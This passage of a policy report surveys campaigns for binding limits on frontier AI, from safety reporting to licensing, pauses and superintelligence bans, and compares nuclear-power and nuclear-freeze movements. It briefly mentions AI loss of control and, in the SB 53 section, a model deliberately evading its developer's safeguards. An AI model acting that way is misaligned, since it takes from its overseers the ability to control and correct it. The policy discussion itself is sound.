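# Social movement strategies for securing binding limits on frontier AI development

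## What campaigns to limit frontier AI demand, and who could grant it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day, together with the work of building something more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean that one system can handle many kinds of task. For example, the same model may write software, draft a contract and explain a blood test. A few companies lead the work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since 2023, campaigners in several countries have tried to put binding limits on frontier AI, meaning restrictions that a state or a court can enforce, unlike a company's own promise.

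Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers who want to regulate it need a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, uses the amount of computation that goes into training a model. An analysis for the California Legislature gives the threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training computation is only a stand-in for capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a fixed cap on computation.

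### Why some people want limits and others do not

The gravest worry is that people will build AI systems they cannot control. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, see a high likelihood of catastrophe, up to human extinction, if AI development continues as it is. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also lists the risks of misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers and a permanent authoritarian regime. The heads of AI companies have given milder warnings. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also testified, praised the technology's benefits and asked for safeguards rather than a halt. Other campaigners start with more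 everyday concerns. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, which aims for binding federal rules by 1 January 2030, begins with anger over data centres, electric bills, layoffs and children's use of AI.

Opponents of limits have serious arguments. A halt would postpone the technology's benefits, in medicine for instance, and Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, count this delay among its drawbacks. One of the central objections in Washington is that the United States would slow down while China carried on, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. President Trump said at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Others doubt that anyone understands the danger well enough to justify coercion. Evidence about AI risk does arrive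 slowly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

### Four demands, from the mildest to the most severe

The mildest demand is safety reporting, which California already requires. Under SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures people and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend hundreds of millions on training. At the federal level, the July 2026 version of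 a bill called the FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Reporting rules like these don't limit what companies build, so a company can file its report and carry on, but the reports give campaigns evidence. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives a similar reason for requiring them, which is that they let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

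Licensing goes further, because a company would need official approval before building or releasing a system. To be binding, it needs a statute that forbids unapproved release and an agency with the power to refuse approval. In December 2026 Congress had two new proposals of roughly this type. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December (press release, Targeted News Service), would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a full licensing regime. A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them even internally. Testing before internal use matters a great deal to anyone who fears loss of control, because a model can do harm inside the laboratory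 that built it before a licence for public release is needed.

The US government has already practised something close to licensing without a licensing statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties then asked the department what legal authority and criteria it had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. Export controls are enforceable, unlike a request that a company chooses to follow. Campaigners can take some encouragement from how fast officials moved, but an administration that restricts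 a model on its own authority can usually lift the restriction the same way.

A conditional pause would stop new development for a time, provided that others stop too. Stop The AI Race (2026), a protest group in San Francisco, wants every AI lab's chief executive to commit publicly to "pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same." The condition addresses the objection that a company that stops alone gives its rivals the lead, but it also gives each company a reason to keep going until the last one agrees to stop. Public commitments are also not binding, and the group itself complains that Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause if its AI became too dangerous. The pledge would become a binding limit only if a legislature ordered every developer in its territory to stop, or if governments agreed on a halt and each enforced it at home.

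Support for slowing down has spread inside the industry. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By September, Amodei and Altman agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Barnett and Scher also want governments to develop the tools first. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, to be built before everyone agrees on when to use it. They think the halt could last decades.

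The most severe demand is a ban on superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. The best-known version is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which has 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signatories. The signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement contains no enforcement scheme. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defends the omission by arguing that people can first establish that they share the view, without asking for a particular policy.

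To ban superintelligence, a legislature would have to define it before it exists, and the proposed definitions differ. The institute means systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the US legislators Sanders and Casar, would also outlaw systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, a threshold a company would cross much sooner. Some agency would then have to notice when a developer was approaching the threshold, and somebody would have to rule on whether scientists had reached consensus. Finke considers giving that job to a council of experts, but notes that governments may disagree with the council about which risks count and may refuse to join an agreement that ties them to its verdict.

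The order of severity is only approximate. A pause would temporarily stop the next model, while a ban on superintelligence might leave today's products alone but could be permanent.

### Who decides, and where a limit can fail

Public pressure can become a binding limit by four routes: legislation, a ballot measure, a court order or a treaty.

On the first route, elected legislators decide. In the United States, a bill normally needs approval from a committee, both houses of Congress and the president, and any of them can stop it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. After a law passes, an agency must still write the detailed rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

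Campaigns can turn to state legislatures when Congress is stuck, but Congress can override state and local laws through preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such attempt in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. A campaign could therefore win a strong federal power and lose its state victories in a single vote. By December, however, none of the three main frontier AI bills under discussion would preempt stronger state laws.

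A ballot measure lets voters decide. About half of US states let citizens propose a law by collecting signatures. The United States has no national ballot measure, but Switzerland lets citizens propose constitutional amendments nationally. Campaigners can fail to collect enough signatures, or lose to an opponent with more money for advertising. A judge may strike the measure down, and in some states the legislature can amend or repeal it after it passes. Federal law can also preempt it, as with any other state law.

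The third route is a lawsuit, which a judge decides, so a campaign doesn't need a majority. The claimant does need standing, the legal right to bring a particular case, which usually requires that the defendant's conduct has harmed the claimant or soon will. There must also be an existing law that the defendant has arguably broken. The claimant can then ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Many cases end early because the judge finds no standing. A higher court can reverse a win, and a legislature can often change the law that a ruling relied on. Courts are also better at stopping one defendant than at regulating an industry, because judges have no staff to license every new model.

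The fourth route is a treaty, which national governments would have to negotiate and ratify. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Any country whose participation is essential can block a treaty by staying out, and the White House has shown little interest. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to build new global governance. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, instead promised to seek common standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027. States that sign a treaty often keep a right to withdraw, and Finke expects that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they gain some technical means of shutting down one another's AI projects.

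### Terms the cases share

A campaign's *target* is the person or body it presses to act. Parents who want a crossing outside a school, for example, go to the town council. A *secondary target* is a business or body that the main opponent depends on, such as a retailer, supplier, investor or insurer. Tenants whose landlord ignores them might write to the bank that holds his mortgage.

A *chokepoint* is a stage of production with so few suppliers or sites that control over it limits the whole activity. For example, if every bakery on an island buys flour from the same mill, closing the mill stops the baking. *Theory of Change*, by the protest group PauseAI, describes Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as chokepoints. Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that print them.

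*Political opportunity* means the features of a political system, such as open courts or proportional voting, that make it easier or harder for a movement to win. For example, a residents' group will get further with a council that takes questions from the public than with one that meets in private. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, whichever side they take. Hardly anyone chooses a mayor over the price of parking, even though nearly everyone would like it to be cheaper. Similarly, a poll showing that a large majority supports limits on AI can reveal little about how those people will vote.

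A *single-site project*, such as a car park planned for a particular road, must be built in one known place, so neighbours can stop it by blocking it there. A *diffuse technology*, such as home brewing, is one that many actors can develop in many places, so stopping one actor does not stop the others. Blocking a diffuse technology in one place tends to cause *displacement*, the movement of the activity to another place or firm. Frontier AI has features of both, because its data centres have street addresses but several firms in more than one country know how to build the models.

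### The choice of cases

The following sections draw evidence from eight campaigns. Four began before or outside the current debate over AI: fights over nuclear power plants in West Germany and Austria, the American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze, resistance to genetically modified crops in Europe, and climate lawsuits. The other four concern AI directly: street protests, local opposition to data centres, campaigning in the 2026 US midterm elections, and a November 2026 lawsuit.

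The selected cases differ in their targets and their results. Nuclear plants and data centres are fixed sites, while the other cases involve things that people make or do in many places, from seeds to carbon emissions. Austria banned nuclear power by law, for example, while the freeze campaign never got the treaty it wanted. Including failures helps avoid crediting success to a tactic that losing campaigns used just as often.

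These eight cases cannot show how often a strategy works, because they were chosen for their contrasts and because well-documented campaigns tend to be the ones that made progress. Hundreds of others folded after a few meetings and left few records. Even if most of the campaigns here that went to court had won, nobody could infer that most such lawsuits win. Accidents, energy prices and changes of government also helped or hindered the older campaigns, which makes it hard to say how much any one tactic contributed. The cases can show how a particular campaign got from a protest to an enforceable rule, or who stopped it on the way.

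## Nuclear power plants in West Germany and Austria: occupations, courts and national bans

In the early 1970s West German governments wanted many more nuclear power plants. The oil crisis of 1973 had exposed the country's dependence on imported fuel, and planners expected electricity demand to grow by 7 per cent a year, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977*. At that rate demand would double in about ten years. Industry built the plants, the federal states licensed them on behalf of the national government, and courts often made the final decision, according to the historian Philipp Gassert's *Kernenergie akzeptabel für die Bevölkerung machen*. Opponents therefore had several targets, and at Wyhl, a village of fewer than 3,000 people on the Upper Rhine, they put pressure on nearly all of them.

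### The coalition at Wyhl

The state of Baden-Württemberg first chose a site in the nearby town of Breisach, at the edge of the Kaiserstuhl wine-growing area. Two friends, the electrician Dieter Berstecher and the winegrower Günter Sacherer, went from village to village with meteorological reports. They told growers that steam from the cooling towers would form fog and block the sun, so the grapes would lose sugar and fine wines would become table wines. The argument won wide support in their home villages. In Sacherer's, 1,021 of 1,090 eligible voters signed an objection, and in Berstecher's, 889 of 891 did, according to the historian Stephen Milder in *Das „Beispiel Wyhl“ und seine Breitenwirkung*. In the university city of Freiburg, educated middle-class residents formed a separate group. Their most effective tool was a poster that showed the cooling towers standing one and a half times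 as high as the cathedral spire.

The state gave up on Breisach after more than 60,000 objections and a procession of some 500 farmers, many on tractors. In July 1973 residents learned that the plant would go to Wyhl instead, 20 kilometres downstream. In a village ballot, 55 per cent of Wyhl's voters said yes, after the council had promised jobs and a swimming pool and people had heard that the state might expropriate them anyway, according to Nußbaum-Jacob's *Ein ungehorsamer Polizist schreibt Geschichte*. Most of the neighbouring villages, which expected fog from the plant but not the benefits promised to Wyhl, opposed it.

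Opponents first tried the official channels, submitting about 96,000 signatures. At a licensing hearing in July 1974, the presiding official skipped topics and left people waiting to speak, so the objectors walked out. Some returned with a black coffin marked "Democracy". In August, 21 citizens' groups from both banks of the Rhine announced that they would occupy the site as soon as building began. They tested this tactic in September across the river at Marckolsheim, France, where a German company planned a lead works. The French government banned the works five months later.

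### What the occupation did and what the lawsuit did

On 22 January 1975 the state issued the first partial building permit for Wyhl. Several municipalities and private citizens sued in the administrative court in Freiburg. Such a lawsuit normally suspends a permit until the court rules, but German law allows the government to order that the permit take effect immediately if this is in the public interest. The state did so, citing a coming shortage of electricity. Its premier, Hans Filbinger, told the state parliament that without Wyhl the first lights would go out by the end of the decade. The court asked the operating company to wait while the judges considered restoring the suspension. The company refused, saying that each month of delay would cost it 6 million Deutschmarks (DM), and workers felled the first trees on 17 February.

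The next morning some 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site and stopped every machine within an hour, according to Milder's account for the Environment & Society Portal. Some stood where trees were due to be felled. Early on 20 February about 600 police officers with dogs and two water cannon cleared the site and arrested 54 people, according to the historian Richard Rohrmoser in *Performative Formen des Protests*. On Sunday 23 February a far larger crowd came back. Rohrmoser puts it at about 30,000 and Archivnachrichten's *Ein Meilenstein der Umweltbewegung* (2024) at about 25,000, while Hans Weide, an off-duty policeman who was there, guessed 10,000 to 12,000. Stones and truncheons were used that afternoon, although the organisers had insisted on non-violence. The police withdrew, and around 2,000 people retook the site and held it for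 more than eight months.

A week after the eviction, national television showed police beating middle-aged demonstrators and turning water cannon on them. Filbinger blamed outside agitators, but viewers could see that these were local people, and some organisers had asked participants to dress respectably. The occupiers kept the site through the spring and summer. About 150 people stood guard each night in the first weeks, and the surrounding villages took turns. In April the occupiers opened an adult-education programme in a round wooden hall they had built. According to the political scientist Ulrich Eith, in *Volkshochschule Wyhler Wald*, only about a quarter of its sessions dealt with nuclear energy, while about 45 per cent covered culture and 13 per cent farming. This mix helps explain why most of the audience came from nearby villages and kept coming.

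The occupiers were also lucky. The day after they retook the site, Weide's superiors ordered him to lead a second, much larger eviction, but he refused. Rohrmoser credits his refusal with stopping the operation. Nußbaum-Jacob, whose account is more detailed, writes that another officer was ready to lead it and instead credits Weide's secret warning to a local pastor. The pastor telephoned the regional bishop, who had Filbinger's private number, and Filbinger postponed the eviction.

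The Freiburg court ordered a halt to construction in March 1975, but on 14 October the higher administrative court in Mannheim lifted the order and let the state proceed with the first stage at its own risk while the main case continued. Construction could have resumed that week if the opponents had relied only on their lawsuit, but they were still occupying the site, so the state negotiated. The occupiers left on 7 November in return for a provisional halt. Under the Offenburg Agreement of 31 January 1976, the state and the operator suspended construction, dropped all proceedings against the occupiers and commissioned new expert reports. The citizens' groups promised to give up occupations and rely on the courts. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the government also guaranteed that construction would not restart before a final judgment.

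The occupation thus restored the protection that the state had removed when it ordered immediate execution, but it could not have lasted ten years. Attendance had fallen sharply after a few weeks, people had vineyards to tend, and some faced damages claims that could have ruined them. A lawsuit needs only a few claimants, lawyers and experts, and supporters here helped pay for them by buying "legal protection vouchers" at DM 5, 10 or 20.

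The anarchist review Interrogations (1978) concluded that the signatures and lawsuits had achieved nothing. That was fair for February 1975, but in March 1977 the Freiburg court had cancelled the permit because the design lacked burst protection, a shell to contain the reactor's pressure vessel if it ruptured. The state could not use police force to overturn that ruling and had to appeal, which took five years. The Mannheim court approved construction in 1982, and about 30,000 people demonstrated again. In October 1983 Filbinger's successor, Lothar Späth, shelved the plant because the region would not need it for the foreseeable future.

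The opponents of the Wyhl plant eventually lost their case when the Federal Administrative Court dismissed their claims on 19 December 1985. It held that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes and risks with their own. This holding matters to anyone who hopes a court will declare a technology too dangerous. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung* shows that a later lawsuit against the Biblis reactor had to contend with it. The Freiburg judges had cancelled the Wyhl permit only over a missing component, and even that ruling was overturned on appeal. By the end of 1985, however, the utility had lost interest in Wyhl. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 the state government called the plant politically unenforceable, and the site is now a nature reserve.

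### From Brokdorf to a national phase-out

Activists elsewhere tried to copy Wyhl and mostly failed. At Brokdorf, on the lower Elbe near Hamburg, attempts to occupy the site in 1976 turned into pitched battles with the police. Milder says this happened because the visitors who admired Wyhl had not seen the years of alliance-building behind it, and because the police had learned from it too. A court halted construction in December 1976 for about four years, and at least 50,000 people protested when work was about to resume in 1981. The plant still opened in 1986 and ran until the end of 2021.

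Scholars disagree about how much the site protests changed national policy. Gassert finds no fundamental change. The main parties still backed nuclear power in the mid-1980s, and in the 1970s more West Germans supported it than opposed it, although many were undecided and opposition rose steeply around the proposed sites. The federal government assumed that people lacked information and spent DM 15 million on a "citizens' dialogue", which ended up paying critics to run seminars. The sociologist Dieter Rucht, cited by Mutz, dates the crisis of German nuclear policy to Wyhl rather than Chernobyl. Both views can be right, because Gassert also says that new plants had become almost impossible to push through by the mid-1980s, but the law still permitted them and existing reactors were still running.

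Changing that law took a political party. Many Wyhl activists helped to found the Greens, according to the Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg, the state's education website, and the Greens became a national party in 1980. West Germany's voting system gave seats to any party with at least 5 per cent of the national vote, even if it came first nowhere, and in March 1983 the Greens entered the Bundestag, the national parliament, with 5.6 per cent. The following year they introduced a bill to close every nuclear plant at once (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die sofortige Stillegung von Atomanlagen*, 1984). On 16 May 1986, less than three weeks after Chernobyl, a committee majority recommended rejecting it (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlußempfehlung*, 1986).

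The Greens had no majority, but they competed for votes with the Social Democrats, who had governed until 1982 under a strongly pro-nuclear chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. In opposition, the Social Democrats turned against nuclear power and adopted a phase-out as party policy in 1986. The two parties formed a national government in 1998 and bargained with the utilities, which agreed in 2000 not to sue for compensation. The law that followed in 2002 banned new commercial plants and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could generate, based on a working life of about 32 years.

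The limit later changed three times. In 2010 a centre-right government under Angela Merkel let the reactors run for 8 to 14 years longer. Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed that decision, closed eight reactors and set the end of 2022 as the last date for the others. The utilities had invested in reliance on the 2010 law, and this time they sued. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. During the energy crisis of 2022, the Bundestag moved the final date to 15 April 2023 (Blecking, 2024). The last three reactors closed that day, 48 years after workers felled the first trees at Wyhl.

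### Austria's vote on a finished plant

Austria got its ban in weeks. Its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube near Vienna, was complete but did not yet have permission to start. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky could have used his parliamentary majority to let it open, but with an election due in 1979, he chose to hold a referendum, which he expected to win. Parliament passed an act that allowed the plant to operate if voters approved it.

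On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of roughly 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives with no particular fear of reactors a reason to vote against him. These voters may well have decided such a close result. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election comfortably.

In December 1978 Austria's parliament passed a law against building nuclear fission power plants or starting up existing ones. It added the ban to the constitution in 1999, so repeal now needs a two-thirds majority. Austria had no working power reactors to close, which made the ban much easier to pass than Germany's phase-out. The country still needed electricity, and utilities later built a coal-fired plant at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from the unused nuclear plant at Zwentendorf.

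### Why the same protests had different results

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). Movements with similar aims arose in all four countries at about the same time, so he looked to the countries' political systems to explain why the movements' tactics and results differed. He examined how easily new demands could enter policymaking, through parties, the legislature and contacts with ministries, and how well the government could carry out a policy once it had chosen one. Governments are better able to carry out their policies if power is centralised, if they control the relevant industry and if courts rarely interfere.

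| Country | Access for new demands | Government's ability to carry out policy | Typical tactics | Effect on nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Party politics, referendum | Policy changed |
| United States | Open | Weak | Hearings, lawsuits, ballot measures | Delay and stalemate |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Demonstrations, occupations, lawsuits | Delay and stalemate |
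| France | Closed | Strong | Demonstrations | Little change |

On this account, movements lobby and litigate where they have access to the political system and confront the state where they do not. Success depends on more than access, because a weak government can fail to carry out its programme even when it has shut its critics out. Kitschelt's example was West Germany, where the established parties ignored the movement for years but state governments and judges could still hold up a reactor. In the long term, this exclusion also gave the movement good reason to start its own party, since no existing one would represent it.

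France had large protests too. In July 1977 tens of thousands marched on the site of a new type of reactor at Creys-Malville. A police grenade killed a demonstrator, Vital Michalon, and construction continued. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* argues that the protests failed because French courts, parties and local governments could not carry the protesters' demands to the officials who made policy. The central government wanted the reactors, and a single state-owned company, Électricité de France, built them.

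The Upper Rhine is a small test of Kitschelt's theory because some of the same people protested on both banks. The first march, in April 1971, was against a reactor at Fessenheim on the French side. That plant opened and ran until 2020, while Wyhl, on the German side, never got beyond site clearance. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Fessenheim was further along when opposition became serious. The French government also gave way over the lead works at Marckolsheim, though that belonged to a private foreign firm and was not part of a national energy programme. France dropped a reactor at Plogoff in Brittany after François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, so protest in France could succeed when an election brought in a sympathetic president.

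Kitschelt compared only four countries, which is very few for a theory with so many parts, and he wrote before the longer-term results were known. Sweden, the most responsive of his cases, decided after its 1980 referendum to close its reactors by 2010 and later abandoned the date. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb extended the comparison to 18 industrial democracies in the years before Chernobyl. He too found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and the viability of the movement's goals. He also found that which opportunities mattered depended on what the movement was demanding. The German campaign achieved its demand to stop new plants long before its demand to close existing ones.

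### Did protest stop the plants, or did economics?

Späth cited imports from France and slow growth in electricity use, and remarked that "the time pressure for Wyhl is gone". He did not say that the protesters had persuaded him. The 7 per cent forecast had been badly wrong, and there had been no power shortage. In the United States, where construction costs rose steeply and demand was also lower than expected, utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Wyhl might also have been cancelled without the protests.

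The best reply is that the occupation and the lawsuit kept Wyhl unbuilt until the demand forecast behind it had collapsed. Workers started at the site in February 1975, so even if construction had taken eight years, the reactor would have been finished by the time Späth decided that nobody needed it. Owners rarely abandon a finished reactor because demand is weak, since most of the cost of nuclear electricity is in building the plant, and fuel is comparatively cheap. The delay also made Wyhl more expensive. The operator put the cost at DM 6 million a month, or DM 72 million a year, but it quoted that figure while refusing a judge's request to wait and had a strong incentive to overstate it.

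Delay did not always stop a plant. Brokdorf's owners lost about four years but finished the plant because they still wanted it. At Wyhl, protest and weak demand both seem to have been necessary, though nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. Blocking Wyhl also did not prevent all of the nuclear generation, since some of the power that made the plant unnecessary came from France, which had kept building reactors despite protests there.

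Economics is a much weaker explanation for why finished plants stood idle. Zwentendorf's owners had already paid for construction and wanted to start the plant. The new reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine, was running when the Federal Administrative Court annulled its permit in 1988, and it never restarted. German utilities welcomed the reactor lifetime extensions of 2010 and demanded compensation when the government revoked them. These companies would have sold nuclear electricity if a referendum, a court ruling and a statute had not stopped them.

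## The Nuclear Weapons Freeze campaign: mass protest aimed at a treaty

Opponents of nuclear weapons in the United States could not stop production by blocking one site, as protesters had stopped the Wyhl reactor, because factories and laboratories all over the country made the weapons. Officials could also reply that the Soviet Union was making them too. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign therefore wanted both governments to stop at the same time. Between 1980 and 1984 it grew from a four-page proposal into one of the largest protest movements in American history. It never achieved a freeze, and historians still disagree about how much it contributed to later arms treaties.

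### Why the demand was simple and bilateral

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student at MIT who had first learned about arms control at a peace research institute in Stockholm, was giving talks to American peace groups. She thought the groups needed a common, attainable goal. Several of them wanted the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons unilaterally. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told a meeting of activists that December that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you."

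Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft that would carry them. She didn't want another campaign against a single weapon because, she argued in a passage that Garrison Lovely's *Freeze AI!* (2026) quotes for today's AI campaigners, most people avoid campaigns that involve technical and numerical arguments and ask only one side to give something up. To oppose a new missile, for instance, a voter needed a view on whether the old ones would survive a Soviet attack, but anyone who thought both countries already had enough weapons could support a freeze. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

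Forsberg argued in her Scientific American article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* that a complete halt would also be easier to verify than a partial one. To enforce a limit of 1,000 missiles, inspectors have to find and count them all, but under a total ban on missile tests, a single test is a violation.

The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, objected that a freeze would make a Soviet lead permanent. The Soviet Union had more warheads on land-based missiles, but the United States had more on submarines and bombers, so whether the Soviets led depended on which weapons were counted. Officials also argued that Moscow would have no reason to accept cuts unless it faced new American weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons."

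### From three Massachusetts districts to a third of the electorate

Forsberg and a colleague, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 in which the campaign would win over peace groups, then churches, unions and other large organisations, then the wider public, before entering electoral politics. Activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait for those steps and put a freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts. Randy Kehler, who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, helped them to collect more than 12,000 signatures. The freeze won 59 per cent of the vote (Cortright, 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*), with majorities in 59 of 62 towns by Wittner's count. According to the historian Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Reagan carried 33 communities in those districts on the same day, and the freeze passed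 in 30 of them. Many people evidently saw no contradiction between a freeze and a president who promised a military build-up.

The national campaign started at a conference in March 1981. Its founders wanted to keep those voters, so they turned down office space from East Coast peace groups and set up headquarters in St Louis, in the Midwest. Reagan's officials unintentionally helped the campaign by talking about limited nuclear war. One defence official promised that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around" to dig shelters. By September 1981, 70 per cent of Americans in a Gallup poll thought nuclear war was a real possibility. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze.

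On Saturday 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York. It was the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the US electorate. It lost only in Arizona and in three of the cities and counties. The votes put pressure on politicians but were advisory, so officials did not have to act on them.

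The closest large contest was in Reagan's home state, California, where the measure won 52 per cent to 48. Supporters had collected over 750,000 signatures, many at "petition parties" and on beaches, and then spent about $2 million on advertising. The businessman Harold Willens paid for much of the campaign and ran it from Los Angeles like a company, which annoyed volunteers in the north of the state. One activist complained that the advertising money had not built local networks that could produce 100 letters to a congressman at short notice. Such networks would have been useful the next year, when the freeze reached Congress.

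Nearly all the large church denominations backed the freeze, apart from the fundamentalist ones, and so did 25 national trade unions and eventually the main union federation, the AFL-CIO. In California the federation had declined to endorse the ballot measure, arguing that the Senate should first ratify an existing arms treaty, SALT II. The Catholic bishops were especially important. Their pastoral letter of May 1983 supported "immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment" of new nuclear weapons, which is nearly Forsberg's wording, though they stopped short of endorsing the campaign by name. Reagan had beaten Jimmy Carter among Catholics by only 47 per cent to 46, and his staff worried about losing them. They chose to claim that the letter agreed with administration policy rather than attack the bishops.

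### The votes in Congress and the 1984 election

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, earlier than the campaign had planned. Cortright, who led the peace group SANE at the time, writes that activists had little choice but to go along, and that they grew more sceptical as members of Congress added qualifications to the text.

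The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982), published the day before the New York march, reported that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had killed the proposal that June. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a freeze by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favour. But on 5 August the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a text calling for reductions, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982).

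Democrats gained more than two dozen House seats that November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. By then the resolution was much weaker, asking American and Soviet negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. It was non-binding, and Reagan's supporters had added a clause under which any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time, as NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* explained. Reagan publicly welcomed the changes. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile of exactly the kind a freeze would have stopped. Members could vote for both because the freeze resolution didn't commit them to anything.

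The Republican-majority Senate voted 58 to 40 on 31 October 1983 to set the freeze aside. It did so again on 5 October 1984, by 55 to 42, according to Voteview.

The White House meanwhile fought the campaign and borrowed from it. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, told officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies that each had to make at least four public appearances against the freeze within 30 days. Reagan claimed in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate it, but a declassified FBI report released the following March contained no evidence of Soviet control. Other staff preferred to imitate the campaign. One aide, James Cicconi, advised in a memo that the administration would not co-opt the movement without adopting the "freeze language". In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down incoming missiles.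 The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him partly as a reply to freeze supporters. Maar thinks the campaign never recovered from SDI, because Reagan could now say that he too wanted to end the nuclear threat.

Reagan's pollster, Richard Wirthlin, still considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in 1984. That January, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in September he received its foreign minister at the White House. His opponent, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze but did not make arms control the main issue of the campaign. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

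In five polls from 1983, support for the freeze averaged 72 per cent, with 20 per cent opposed, so millions of people who favoured it must have voted for Reagan in 1984. Most voters agreed with the campaign, but few chose a president on that basis, especially once both candidates were promising to negotiate.

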